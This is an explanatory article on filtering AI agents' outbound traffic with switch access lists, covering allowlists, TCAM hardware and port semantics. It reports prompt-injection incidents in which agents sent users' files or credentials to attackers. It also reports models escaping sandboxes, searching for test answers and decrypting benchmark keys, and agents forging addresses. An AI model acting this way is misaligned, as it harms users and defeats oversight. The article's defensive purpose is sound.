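# Filtering AI agents' outbound traffic by address and port: what switch access lists can and cannot limit

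## What is an agent's network reach, and what can a packet filter see of it?

A multilayer switch connects the machines on a local network and forwards packets, the units in which data travels, in hardware. Unlike an ordinary switch, it can also read the internet addresses and port numbers in each packet. Its operator can therefore give it an access list, which is an ordered list of rules that permit or deny packets based on those values. The switch applies the list to every packet at the full speed of the link and does not examine the data the packet carries.

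An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it run commands and use tools, many of which use the network, over many steps. Operators can limit where an agent's packets go by placing an access list between its machine and the outside world. The list works the same way whether or not anybody can read the traffic or tell why the agent sent it. It is harder to say how far the list limits the agent's effects, because that depends on what the permitted services will do on request.

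### From a tool call to a packet

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Its running example is a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime, the program around the model, assembles a prompt from the request, the descriptions of the available tools and stored facts such as the user's location. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The runtime parses this text, runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps.

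The model itself never touches the network. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a hobbyist guide of November 2026, puts weight on this: a model's weights cannot open a connection, so whoever controls the tools' network controls the agent's. (If the model runs in a provider's data centre, the runtime also has to send every prompt there, which adds one destination that no allowlist can leave out.)

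Suppose that the agent's machine has the address 192.0.2.10. The weather tool starts from the name of the weather service, and it sends a short query to a DNS server, which translates names into addresses. The answer is 203.0.113.20. The tool then asks the operating system for a connection to that address at port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and the operating system picks a temporary port for its own end, say 51500. Once the connection stands, the tool hands over its request for the forecast. The operating system puts a TCP header in front of the request and an IP header in front of that, and an Ethernet header goes on last. The packet on the wire then looks like this, from front to back:

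| Part | Layer | Contents in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 2 (data link) | Hardware addresses of the agent's machine and of the next device on the path |
| IP header | 3 (network) | Source 192.0.2.10, destination 203.0.113.20, protocol 6 (meaning TCP) |
| TCP header | 4 (transport) | Source port 51500, destination port 443, sequence numbers, flags |
| Payload | above 4 | The request for the forecast, encrypted |

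The layer numbers come from a seven-layer model of networking, which *Network Firewalls*, by Ingham and Forrest, matches to the Internet's protocols. Layer 3 carries a packet across networks to the right machine, and layer 4 delivers it to the right program there. The main layer 4 protocols are TCP and UDP. TCP delivers a reliable stream of bytes and suits web requests or file transfers. UDP carries single messages and suits short exchanges, such as the DNS query above. Its header is shorter than TCP's but has the same two port fields.

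With an encrypted protocol such as HTTPS, the tool and the server share keys that no device along the path holds, so switches and routers cannot read the payload. They can still read the Ethernet, IP and TCP headers, which are not encrypted.

### Five fields and an ordered list

Most filter rules use only five values from these headers: source address, destination address, protocol number, source port and destination port. *Boolean Expressions in Firewall Analysis* (2022) lists these five as the usual basis of firewall rules, and the same five appear in *Access control list processing in hardware*, a Cisco patent filed in 1998 by Bechtolsheim and Cheriton. Packets with the same five values form a flow, which in practice is one direction of one connection. The replies from the weather service form a second flow, with the addresses and ports swapped.

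Each rule gives an action and a range of values for each of the five fields. A range can be a single address, or every port from 0 to 65535. A rule matches a packet if all five of the packet's values fall within the rule's ranges. The filter checks only these five values and takes the action of the first matching rule in the list.

Egress is traffic that leaves the environment where the agent runs. *A Tutorial on Network Security* (2014) uses the term "egress filter" for a filter that lets packets out only to specific networks or over specific protocols. An operator cannot list every destination that should be blocked, because a machine can contact billions of addresses. The alternative is default deny, which lecture notes from Rutgers University define as "block everything except specifically allowed traffic". The notes recommend it for incoming traffic and describe egress filtering as less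 common but increasingly important, because a compromised internal machine can send data out or fetch more malware.

An allowlist is an access list built on default deny. For the weather agent, with a DNS server at 198.51.100.53, three rules are enough:

1. Permit UDP from 192.0.2.10, any port, to 198.51.100.53, port 53.
2. Permit TCP from 192.0.2.10, any port, to 203.0.113.20, port 443.
3. Deny everything.

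Connections to any other machine, or to a different port on the weather server, fall through to rule 3. But if the agent sends the weather service a copy of the user's password file instead of a forecast request, all five fields have the same values as before, so rule 2 permits the packets.

### Direct and indirect reach

An agent's direct reach is everywhere its packets can go. Under an allowlist, this means the combinations of address, protocol and port that the rules permit, and there are two in the example. The agent's indirect reach is everything it can affect through the services at those places. An operator can read the direct reach from the allowlist, but not the indirect reach.

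Suppose the spreadsheet is stored in an online office service that lets users share documents by email with anyone, and the operator adds a rule for that service's address. If the agent shares a document full of private data this way, its packets go only to the office service, whose own machines then deliver the email over links that don't pass through the switch. The new rule adds one entry to the agent's direct reach and every mailbox in the world to its indirect reach. The weather service adds very little if it only accepts a place name and returns a forecast, because its owner learns little more than what the agent puts in the request.

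Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an incident involving its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, whose allowlist had to include Anthropic's own API. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The allowlist worked as designed, because the destination was permitted. Anthropic had thought of the list as a "destination filter" and now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function available at that destination. The filter was a proxy that checked domain names, but a switch rule permitting the same service would also have let the upload through.

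The problem predates agents. In the 1994 chapter *Firewall Gateways*, Cheswick and Bellovin discussed "transitive trust", in which machine A in effect trusts C because A trusts B and B trusts C, whatever A's owner intended. Ingham and Forrest describe a firewall as a permeable membrane. It is useful only because it lets some traffic through, and any traffic it lets through could be used for an attack.

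### Four cases a filter might face

An agent can send an unwanted packet for very different reasons, but the filter makes the same decision in every case because the packet header doesn't include the reason. The reason does affect what happens after a denial, and therefore how much an operator can expect from the filter.

The mildest case is a mistake. Anthropic observes that less capable models are more likely to misread a situation and make obvious errors. Default deny handles errors such as a wrong address in a script or a made-up server name well, because no rule permits a destination that nobody planned for. InsiderLLM describes agents running the Qwen3.8 model that contacted invented Alibaba Cloud addresses, both in a laboratory sandbox and on private machines. The guide is a weak source and gives no cause, so these may not have been mistakes. Its recommended remedy, letting the tools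 reach only listed destinations, applies either way.

An agent may also act on hostile text that it has read, an attack known as prompt injection, in which the attacker has chosen the destination in advance. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving the coding agent Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, and it did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped this, by keeping the credentials out of reach and by blocking the outbound request whatever the intent behind it. An allowlist would have blocked that server, but not a destination already on the list, which is what the attacker used in the Cowork incident. Attackers can guess many of the usual entries.

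The third case is an agent that oversteps its limits to complete its task, with no attacker involved. Anthropic has seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. In the company's experience, more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. After a denied connection, a mistaken agent may simply report failure, but this kind of agent may try other destinations that still work. An operator therefore has to judge the allowlist as a whole, including what its services can do in combination.

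Finally, an agent may have full administrator rights on its own machine, in which case it can change any filter that runs there. It can also send packets with any header values it chooses, including a false source address, and Ingham and Forrest note that machines on a local network can easily impersonate one another this way. The possibility that an agent controls its machine is the main argument for filtering in a separate device. Anthropic follows the same logic in Cowork's virtual machine, where two of the six main isolation mechanisms sit outside the guest operating system and so would still work if an agent gained full control inside it. A switch is further out still, but if its rules permit more to a neighbouring machine than to the agent's, the agent could gain the neighbour's permissions by forging its source address. A rule tied to the physical socket that the agent's machine is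 plugged into avoids this.

### Packet filtering from gateways to switches

Ingham and Forrest date packet filtering for security to a paper from Digital Equipment Corporation, Mogul (1989), *Simple and Flexible Datagram Access Controls for Unix-based Gateways*. The practice is slightly older, since Mogul describes commercial gateways (machines that join two networks) from Proteon that already screened packets by address, and others from Cisco that also used protocol and port numbers. Without filtering, joining two networks let outsiders send packets to every host in the organisation. Every host therefore had to be secure, but some organisations had tens of thousands of badly managed workstations.

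Mogul's program, *screend*, ran on an ordinary Unix gateway. The kernel held each packet and passed its headers to *screend*, which checked them against a configuration file to determine whether to accept or reject the packet. Like a modern allowlist, *screend* applied its rules in file order and normally rejected any packet that matched none of them. It was slow by later standards, delaying each packet by about 1 millisecond, or 4.5 milliseconds when it had to search 100 rules, and the gateway became overloaded at around 200 packets per second.

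A gateway may split a large packet into fragments, and only the first contains the port numbers, so a filter cannot read them in the later fragments. *Screend* remembered the first fragment and treated the later ones the same way. Some other filters dropped a forbidden first fragment and let the rest through, assuming the receiver could not reassemble them. Chapman warned in a 1992 conference paper, *Network (In)Security Through IP Packet Filtering*, that this was dangerous for outbound traffic because the later fragments could still carry valuable data out.

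Chapman also showed that even a short list can easily go wrong. In one example, a company opens a single subnet to a partner university but wants to keep a disreputable part of the university out of everything else. Three rules achieve this in the order written. Some routers of the time re-sorted rules to put the most specific source address first, and on those routers one of the three rules, which was unnecessary anyway, blocked packets that the company meant to admit.

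For agents, the assumption behind this early work matters more than its bugs. Chapman's goal was to keep outsiders from breaking in and insiders from exposing data by accident, and he explicitly excluded insiders who subvert security on purpose. An agent behind a filter is an insider. The honest mistake fits Chapman's assumption, but the other three cases fit it poorly or contradict it. There was some precedent for guarding against outbound leaks, since Ingham and Forrest report that Digital built its early corporate gateways chiefly for that purpose. They add that no firewall can stop a hostile employee who burns the data onto a disc and walks out. An agent can't do the same as long as the filtered link is the only one its machine has and nobody carries the data out for it.

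Switches came to filtering later than routers. Gai's *The history of network switching* describes the switches of the early 1990s as pure layer-2 devices, which looked up a frame's hardware address in a table and forwarded it without knowing its content. Routers did the filtering, largely in software, and fell behind as links grew faster. Bechtolsheim and Cheriton estimated that a router with a large access list might handle as few as 10,000 packets per second, while a one-gigabit link could deliver about 1.5 million short packets in that time. Their patent moved the list into a memory chip that compares a packet's header with all the rules at once. By November 1998 the trade press was covering the first "layer 4 switches", and Route Fifty's *Advances in Layer 3 switch technology are boon to LAN security* (1998) named Cisco and Bay Networks among the makers. The article was mostly about giving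 some traffic priority and spreading load across servers, but it also said that routers already filtered by port number and that fast switches should too.

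## How does a switch check every packet against a rule list at full speed?

### The time budget

The one-gigabit links of 1998 could deliver about 1.5 million short packets per second. Many data-centre switches now have 400-gigabit ports, including some models in the Nexus 9000 series (Cisco, 2023), which leaves proportionally less time to check each packet.

The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes long. Eight bytes of preamble go ahead of it so that the receiver can synchronise, and the sender has to leave a gap as long as 12 bytes before the next frame. Each frame therefore takes up at least 84 bytes, or 672 bits, on the wire:

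400,000,000,000 ÷ 672 ≈ 595 million packets per second

That leaves about 1.7 nanoseconds per packet, or five clock cycles on a 3-gigahertz processor. *A Computational Approach to Packet Classification* (Rashelbach, Rottenstreich and Silberstein, 2020) gives the delay of a single read from a processor's large shared cache as up to 90 cycles. About 18 more packets could arrive during that one read, and a program needs several reads to search a long rule list.

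Most traffic is less demanding because full-size frames take up 1,538 bytes each, so only about 33 million fit into a second. But nothing stops a machine from sending only short packets, and an agent with administrator rights could do so deliberately.

Each stage of the filter has to be ready for a new packet every 1.7 nanoseconds, but a packet can take longer than that to pass through the whole filter. The switch works like an assembly line. While one stage compares a packet against the rules, an earlier stage reads the next packet's headers.

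### An example rule list

Suppose that a company runs its agents on machines in the subnet 10.1.20.0/24. The "/24" means that all addresses in the subnet share their first 24 bits, so the subnet runs from 10.1.20.0 to 10.1.20.255. The agents use a model that an outside provider hosts, and the provider's API has the address block 203.0.113.128/25, which runs from 203.0.113.128 to 203.0.113.255. Inside the company, the agents may fetch software from a package mirror (a local copy of public code libraries) at 10.1.5.10 and look up names on a name server at 10.1.5.53. They may reach nothing else:

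1. Permit TCP from 10.1.20.0/24, any port, to 203.0.113.128/25, port 443.
2. Permit TCP from 10.1.20.0/24, any port, to 10.1.5.10, port 443.
3. Permit UDP from 10.1.20.0/24, any port, to 10.1.5.53, port 53.
4. Deny everything.

The switch applies this list to packets that arrive from the agent subnet. Replies travel in the other direction and need separate treatment.

### From packet to decision

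When a packet arrives, a circuit called the parser finds the headers and copies the five fields into a single string of bits called the key. Two 32-bit addresses, two 16-bit port numbers and an 8-bit protocol number add up to 104 bits. In practice the key also includes a label for the list that applies, because one memory can hold the lists for many of the switch's physical ports.

The switch then looks up the key in a ternary content-addressable memory, or TCAM. Ordinary memory takes a location number and returns the data stored there, whereas content-addressable memory takes data and returns the location that holds it. Every location has its own comparison circuits, which all work at the same time. The memory is "ternary" because each stored bit can be 0, 1 or "don't care", written x below, which matches both 0 and 1. A pattern matches if all its specified bits agree with the input, and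 if several patterns match, the first one applies (Sadeh, 2022, *On Ranges and Partitions in Optimal TCAMs*).

The hardware stores each entry as a value and a mask. A 1 in the mask means "compare this bit" and a 0 means "ignore it". An entry with value V and mask M matches the key K when

(K XOR V) AND M = 0

The XOR marks every bit where the key and the value differ, and the AND discards differences in bits that the mask ignores. A Cisco troubleshooting guide for Catalyst 9000 switches shows entries in this form on a working device. A rule for the single source 10.1.1.1 has the value 0a010101 in hexadecimal and the mask ffffffff, so all 32 bits must match. A rule that matches any destination has a destination mask of all zeros.

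The example list becomes four entries. In the first three, the source address is 00001010 00000001 00010100 xxxxxxxx and the source port is sixteen x's. The other fields are:

| Entry | Destination address | Protocol | Destination port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11001011 00000000 01110001 1xxxxxxx | 00000110 | 00000001 10111011 | permit |
| 2 | 00001010 00000001 00000101 00001010 | 00000110 | 00000001 10111011 | permit |
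| 3 | 00001010 00000001 00000101 00110101 | 00010001 | 00000000 00110101 | permit |
| 4 | x in every position | x in every position | x in every position | deny |

Suppose the agent at 10.1.20.15 sends a TCP packet from port 51500 to the model API at 203.0.113.200, port 443. The last byte of the destination address is 200, or 11001000 in binary. Its first bit is 1, as entry 1 requires, and the packet also matches all the other bits specified in entry 1. Entries 2 and 3 fail on the destination address. Entry 4 matches every packet, so the TCAM outputs two matches. A circuit called the priority encoder passes on only the lowest-numbered match, which is entry 1. The switch reads the action for entry 1, "permit", from ordinary memory and forwards the packet.

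The same agent next tries to reach the weather service from the earlier example, at 203.0.113.20, port 443. The last byte of the address is 20, or 00010100 in binary, which starts with a 0. The packet differs from entry 1 in only one compared bit, but that is enough to prevent a match. Only entry 4 matches, so the switch drops the packet.

According to Chang, Dogga and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling IP Lookup to Large Databases using the CRAM Lens*, a TCAM searches all its entries in one clock cycle, so the search takes the same time for four entries as for four thousand. Mogul's *screend*, by comparison, became slower as its list grew. But a TCAM needs three times as many transistors per bit as the fast on-chip memory known as SRAM, and Chang and colleagues give its power consumption as hundreds of watts. The programmable switch chip they used, Intel's Tofino-2, contains 19 times more SRAM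 than TCAM.

A switch does not always notify the sender when it drops a packet. On an older line of Cisco switches, a packet denied by a router access list triggers an "unreachable" message to the sender by default, but the switch passes at most ten denied packets per second to its processor to generate these messages. Port and VLAN access lists on the same switches drop packets silently, so an agent's tool would have to wait for its connection attempt to time out.

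### Port, VLAN and router lists

An operator can attach an access list at three points. A port list applies to one physical socket on the switch. A VLAN list applies to a virtual local network, a group of ports that the switch treats as a separate network. A router list applies where the switch passes traffic from one subnet to another. According to Cisco, port lists on the Nexus 9000 control traffic within a VLAN, while VLAN lists can also control traffic between subnets.

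If the short example list is applied as a router list, it covers every packet to the mirror, the name server or the model API, since all of these are outside the agent subnet. It does not cover packets between two agents in the subnet, because the switch delivers those without routing them. An operator who wants to block traffic between agents also needs a port or VLAN list.

When several lists apply to a packet, it has to pass all of them. Juniper's QFX switches apply port, VLAN and router filters in that order to incoming packets, and in reverse to outgoing ones, according to *Troubleshooting Firewall Filter Configuration*. To avoid a sequence of lookups, software on the older Catalyst 4500 merges the three lists into one set of entries for incoming packets and another for outgoing packets, Cisco explains. The switch searches both sets at the same time and drops the packet if either search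 returns "deny". A 2026 flaw, described in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33773*, made some Juniper switches apply only one of two outgoing filters.

Many switches deny whatever no rule permits, even if the operator leaves out rule 4. Cisco's Catalyst 9000 guide gives an example with two written rules, both permitting traffic from 10.1.1.1. The switch reported three rules, and the third was the implicit deny. It let through all five test messages from 10.1.1.1 and none of the five from 10.1.1.3, an address that no written rule mentioned.

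Not all manufacturers follow this convention. Allied Telesis' *Access Control Lists (ACLs)* states that the company's hardware lists end in an implicit "permit all else", while its software lists end in an implicit deny. In such a hardware list, rules 1 to 3 would block nothing without rule 4. Writing out the final deny uses at most one entry and removes any doubt about the default.

"Everything" in rule 4 is also limited to IPv4 packets. According to the older Cisco guide, each type of list filters only its own type of traffic, so a list of hardware addresses never matches IP packets. IPv4 and IPv6, the two versions of the Internet Protocol in use, also have separate lists. If the agents' machines have IPv6 addresses as well and the operator has written only the IPv4 list above, their IPv6 packets are not filtered. An IPv4 list also doesn't filter ARP, the protocol a machine uses to find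 the hardware address for an IP address on its local network. ARP requests stay within the VLAN, and blocking them has side effects. In another test in the Catalyst 9000 guide, a list that permitted a single hardware address dropped a second machine's ARP requests, and that machine could no longer start communicating with its neighbour.

Operators can also enter the wrong mask, because many access-list commands use inverted masks, in which a 0 bit means "compare" and a 1 bit means "ignore". In an example from Allied Telesis, 192.168.1.1 with the mask 0.0.0.0 matches only that address, but with the mask 255.255.255.255 it matches any address. In ordinary subnet notation, the second mask would match exactly one address. An operator who confuses the two notations could permit traffic to the whole internet instead of one server.

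### Why port ranges are costly

Each rule in the example needs only one entry because its ports are either exact or unrestricted. A port range may need more, because a ternary pattern with its x's at the end covers a block of numbers whose size is a power of two and which starts at a multiple of that size. Any other range takes several blocks, each with its own entry.

Operators often want to permit ports 1024 to 65535, which leaves out the low numbers traditionally reserved for well-known services. This takes six patterns:

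| Ports | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 1024–2047 | 000001xxxxxxxxxx |
| 2048–4095 | 00001xxxxxxxxxxx |
| 4096–8191 | 0001xxxxxxxxxxxx |
| 8192–16383 | 001xxxxxxxxxxxxx |
| 16384–32767 | 01xxxxxxxxxxxxxx |
| 32768–65535 | 1xxxxxxxxxxxxxxx |

The worst case is the range from 1 to 65534, which leaves out only the two end points. The lower half splits into the blocks 1, 2–3, 4–7, and so on up to 16384–32767, which makes 15. The upper half mirrors the lower half and needs another 15. In general, a range of w-bit numbers needs at most 2w − 2 blocks, or 30 for 16-bit ports. *Data Path Processing in Fast Programmable Routers* credits this bound to Feldmann and Muthukrishnan. If a rule has ranges for both the source and destination ports, each pair of source and destination blocks needs its own entry, so one rule can take up 30 × 30 = 900 entries.

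In the example, restricting the agents' source ports to 1024–65535 would turn each of the three permit rules into six entries, and the list would grow from 4 entries to 19. Because the switch applies the first rule that matches, the operator could instead add a rule at the top that denies source ports 0 to 1023 and leave the permit rules unchanged. Those ports form the single block 000000xxxxxxxxxx, so the new rule needs only one entry and the list grows to 5. This works here because no later rule has to permit a low source port. In a longer list, the new rule might block traffic that the operator wanted to allow.

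Some switches have comparators, small circuits that test whether a port number lies within a range before the TCAM lookup. The result becomes an extra bit in the lookup key, so a rule with a port range needs only one entry. In an example for the Catalyst 9000, Cisco fits four rules with ranges and inequalities into four TCAM entries by using seven comparison units.

Comparators are scarce too. Cisco's older switches have up to 32, each able to hold one range or two simpler conditions such as "greater than 10". The Catalyst 4500 allows six or eight different conditions per list, depending on the model, and expands any further ones into extra entries. The Nexus 9000 has no comparators for its outgoing lists. A Cisco bug report reproduced by BugZero shows that a single port range is therefore split into blocks such as 1024–2047 and 2048–4095. As a result, the same allowlist can take up more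 room on the outgoing side of a switch than on the incoming side.

Named groups of addresses or ports cause a similar expansion. An operator can write one short rule, but the switch still installs an entry for every combination. This can also hide a mistake, as an example in the older Cisco guide shows. The example combines a group of three sources with a group of three port conditions: equal to 100, greater than 200, and not equal to 300. According to the guide, the port group matches port 100 and every port above 200 except 300. But the printed expansion has nine separate permit rules, three for each source. Taken literally, these rules permit all ports, because port 300 matches "greater than 200" and every other port matches "not equal to 300".

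### How many rules fit

Published table sizes range from under two thousand entries to tens of thousands. The Cisco figures below come from the company's documents on the two product lines. The Juniper figure comes from a user's device output in the forum thread *ex4300 tcam entries not being installed*. For Tofino-2, Chang and colleagues report 480 blocks per pipeline, each with 512 rows of 44 bits. A 104-bit key needs three blocks side by side, so a pipeline holds at most 81,920 entries.

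| Hardware | Entries |
|---|---|
| Juniper EX4300, one type of filter | 1,792 |
| Cisco Nexus 9000, smallest total listed for router lists | 4,608 incoming, 1,792 outgoing |
| Cisco Nexus 9000, largest total listed for router lists | 54,272, shared between incoming and outgoing |
| Cisco Catalyst 4500 | 8,000 or 16,000 in each direction |
| Intel Tofino-2, one pipeline | 81,920 at most |

The usable space is often smaller. Cisco measured its Nexus figures with nearly all other uses of the TCAM switched off, but the same memory normally also serves functions such as traffic priorities and address translation. An operator can change how the switch divides its TCAM, but the change takes effect only after a restart. The largest chip consists of four slices, each serving its own ports with 13,568 entries, so no single port can use all 54,272. On some versions of the Catalyst 4500, masks can run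 out before entries do, because groups of eight entries have to share a mask. In one of Cisco's examples, a region of the table had used 89 percent of its masks but only 49 percent of its entries.

The example allowlist fits easily into any of these tables. On the Nexus 9000, each of the list's three permit rules takes a second entry for packet fragments, so the list takes seven entries including the final deny. An IPv6 version would need twice as many, since each IPv6 rule takes two entries. If many ports use the same port list, the switch stores it only once per chip.

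A switch can run out of space when the lists are long and all different. A hundred agents, each with its own list of 50 permitted destinations, would need 100 × (50 + 50 + 1) = 10,100 entries. That is more than twice what the smallest Nexus chip can hold, though it would fit into one slice of the largest. An operator could save space by permitting whole address blocks instead of single addresses, but the agents could then reach more destinations directly. Arista, another switch maker, says its switches mask off bits where possible to reduce the number of entries. For example, 10.1.5.10 and 10.1.5.11 differ only in their last bit, so one entry can cover both without admitting any other address.

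How much space a rule list will take is hard to judge from its written form. In the EX4300 thread, one rule named "allow-udp-source" needed 117 entries, and the whole filter needed 342. A second EX4300 had only 135 entries free and could not install the filter.

### What happens when the table is full

When a switch has no TCAM space left for a new rule, the safest response is to refuse the rule with an error, so the operator knows it is not in force. In a forum thread about a Ruckus switch, *limit tcam acl icx 7850*, an operator reports getting such an error after trying to add a rule.

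When a list does not fit in the TCAM, the Catalyst 4500 logs a warning and applies the leftover rules in software on its processor. Cisco explains that the switch fills the TCAM from the top of the list down, so the leftover rules are usually those at the bottom. The switch still enforces them, but packets that match them move more slowly and may overload the processor. The bottom rule of an allowlist is the final deny, so an agent that keeps trying forbidden destinations could slow the switch down for everyone else, even though none of those packets get through. The switch has no software fallback for traffic-priority and rate-limit policies, and leaves them out if they do not fit.

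On Juniper's QFX switches, a filter that exceeds the available space does not take effect at all. Juniper states that the switch still completes the commit, the step that puts a new configuration into force, and only writes a message to the system log. An interface without a filter forwards everything, so an allowlist that is slightly too long may block nothing, even though the saved configuration contains it. According to documentation for an older Juniper release, there is no way to predict which filters the switch will install after a restart if too many are configured. It may leave out filters that worked before and install ones it had rejected.

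Saku Ytti, a network operator, argued unsuccessfully to Juniper's support staff that a full table should make the commit fail. In the mailing-list post *Cannot program filter*, Ytti (2022) was "absolutely certain" that many networks run filters very different from the ones their operators believe they have. This is one experienced person's judgement, and Ytti gave no count, but Juniper's description makes it plausible.

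Changing how the TCAM is divided can have a similar effect on Cisco's switches. Cisco warns that if an operator removes the region a feature needs, the Nexus 9000 deletes that feature's configuration from the interface at the next restart. Cisco gives address translation as its example but states the rule for features in general. An allowlist deleted this way would leave its interface open.

A useful test of an agent's allowlist is therefore to send a packet that the switch should drop and check that it does. On the Catalyst 9000, the usual command for displaying an access list does not count packets filtered in hardware, so it may not show the drop. Cisco points to a separate hardware counter, which registered 11 dropped frames in Cisco's own test.

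### Network cards, cloud hosts and learned lookup

The same filtering can be done outside a switch. Chang and colleagues say that their lookup methods could be used for access lists, and that the chips on some programmable network cards, such as Nvidia's BlueField and AMD's Pensando, also contain TCAM. Such a card could check an agent's packets as they leave the server. In a cloud, a customer normally has no access to the provider's switches, but software on the host machine can apply a rule list to each virtual machine. Rashelbach and colleagues designed their method for this kind of software filter on ordinary servers, where a single virtual network device may have hundreds of thousands of rules.

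Without a TCAM, a program has to avoid comparing each packet with every rule. Traditional methods use decision trees, which narrow down the candidates field by field, or hash tables, which group rules by the number of address bits they specify. Both slow down when the rule list outgrows the processor's fast caches, so some newer methods use neural networks to find the matching rule. The operator still writes the rules, and the neural network only speeds up the search. A learned policy would instead be a model trained on past traffic to select which packets to let through. An operator could not tell from such a model what an agent can reach directly, as they can from an allowlist.

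Rashelbach and colleagues' method, NuevoMatch, groups rules into sets whose ranges do not overlap in one chosen field. For each set, a small neural network uses the packet's value in that field to predict the matching rule's position in the sorted set. The method calculates the largest possible prediction error in advance. It can do this because the network's output is made up of straight-line segments, so the error only has to be checked at a limited number of points. The program searches all positions within that margin of error, compares the packet's remaining fields with the rule it finds, and takes the highest-priority match across all sets. A traditional method handles rules that don't fit into a large set. Rashelbach and colleagues proved that the lookup always finds the right range, so the final decision is the same as with a plain search of the list. The networks for 500,000 rules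 take up 35 kilobytes, and a lookup takes tens of nanoseconds, which is fast for software but far longer than the 1.7 nanoseconds available.

NuevoMatch loses its advantage when many rules overlap. Liao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TaNG*, found that NuevoMatch's neural networks covered only 0.81 percent of one list of 512,000 rules. Their system uses a single neural network on a graphics processor to predict which group of rules contains the match, then searches that group. It averaged about 11 million packets per second on lists of this size. That is 12 times NuevoMatch's rate in the same test setup, but less than 2 percent of what a 400-gigabit link can deliver.

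TaNG does not guarantee a correct result. If the predicted group contains no matching rule, the system searches the other groups. But if the group contains a match with lower priority than the correct one, the system accepts that match. Accuracy was at least 99.993 percent on every list that Liao and colleagues tested, which allows up to about 70 wrong results per million packets. They advise against using the system where strict correctness matters.

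For an allowlist, the consequences depend on the order of the rules. In the example list, every permit rule comes before the single deny. A packet to a forbidden destination matches only the deny, so TaNG could not let it out by mistake, although it could wrongly block a permitted packet. But if a list puts a specific deny above a broader permit, for instance to exclude one server from a permitted block, choosing the lower-priority match would let a forbidden packet out.

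## What do port numbers and connection state tell the filter?

### Ports as a convention

Rule 1 of the example list permits TCP packets from the agents to port 443 of the model API. The switch checks the port number but doesn't inspect the data, so it would pass any other kind of data as well as encrypted web traffic.

According to *Recommendations on Using Assigned Transport Port Numbers* (Touch, 2015), a port number keeps a machine's connections apart and identifies the service a client wants. Only the second use needs a public registry, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority maintains. As of 2014, about 5,850 TCP ports and 5,570 UDP ports had an assigned service. These assignments are defaults that nothing enforces. If two machines agree to run a web service on port 53, which is normally used for DNS, a firewall that blocks port 80 but permits port 53 will let the web traffic through.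 Touch therefore warns that any device between the endpoints can be wrong about what a port means.

How much this matters depends on the address in the rule. If a rule permits port 53 on every address, an agent can reach any outside server whose owner runs a program on that port. Rule 3 permits port 53 only on the company's own name server, so an agent can reach only the program that answers there. The server's administrator decides which program that is, and the switch cannot detect a change.

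### How well ports identify applications

Moore and Papagiannaki (2005), in *Toward the Accurate Identification of Network Applications*, measured how accurately port numbers identify applications on the internet link of a research campus with about 1,000 staff. They recorded all packets for 24 hours, including payloads, and worked out, partly by hand, which application had produced almost every packet. Using port numbers alone, they could identify the application correctly for 69 percent of the bytes, wrongly for about 0.3 percent, and not at all for 30 percent.

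Most of the unidentified bytes were file transfers over FTP, which opens a second connection on a port that the two machines agree on during the session. Email came to 3.62 percent of bytes by either method. Moore and Papagiannaki attribute this to a site's need to exchange mail with other sites, since moving its mail to another port would cut it off. Peer-to-peer and attack traffic made up 2.7 percent of the bytes, and the port method identified none of it.

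Proportions from one campus two decades ago are a poor guide to today's. *LZR* (Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric, 2023) reports 2019 scans of random samples of all IPv4 addresses, which tried 30 protocols on the services that answered. Only 3 percent of HTTP services were on port 80, and only 6.4 percent of services using TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS, were on port 443. But of the hosts on port 443 that acknowledged data, 89 percent used HTTPS. A service on port 443 is therefore probably a web server, but an operator who blocks that port to stop web traffic will miss most web servers, because they use other ports. This is another reason to prefer default deny. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanning service that now tracks 794 million IPv4 services, and reports that most still do not run on their assigned port.

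The client also chooses what to send. According to *Cloud Watching* (2023), at least 15 percent of the scanners that contacted ports 80 and 8080, both assigned to HTTP, tried another protocol.

Port numbers also reveal less than they used to about which application is in use, because so many applications share one port. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) calls port-based identification largely obsolete, partly because HTTPS now carries very different applications, often within a single connection. Help Net Security's *What Cloudflare’s 2025 internet review says about attacks, outages, and traffic shifts* reports that at the end of 2025, HTTPS accounted for over 95 percent of the requests observed by Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for many websites. That figure counts protocols, not ports, but HTTPS uses port 443 unless a web address specifies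 another.

A growing part of this traffic uses QUIC instead of TCP. QUIC is a newer transport protocol that runs over UDP, usually also on port 443, and carries the latest version of HTTP. Cloudflare put that version at 21 percent of requests in 2025. The share varies widely between companies. *Waiting for QUIC* (Mücke, 2025) reports that QUIC makes up 89 percent of Meta's outgoing traffic. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) counted QUIC on 10,208 domains, about 32 percent of its total.

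The example list has no rule for UDP port 443, so rule 4 drops QUIC packets. A client that tries QUIC normally falls back to TCP, so the agents face little more than a short delay on the first attempt. Permitting QUIC would be inconvenient because a simple filter cannot easily identify UDP replies.

### Letting replies in

Suppose the agent at 10.1.20.15 opens a connection from its port 51500 to the model API at 203.0.113.200, port 443. The agent's first TCP packet has the SYN flag, which requests a connection. The API replies with a packet that has both the SYN and ACK ("acknowledgement") flags. The agent then sends an ACK, and nearly every later packet in either direction has the ACK flag.

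Rules 1 to 4 cover only the packets that the agents send. If the operator also applies default deny to packets going to the agents, a second list has to admit the replies:

- R1. Permit TCP from 203.0.113.128/25, port 443, to 10.1.20.0/24, any port, if ACK or RST is set.
- R2. Permit TCP from 10.1.5.10, port 443, to 10.1.20.0/24, any port, if ACK or RST is set.
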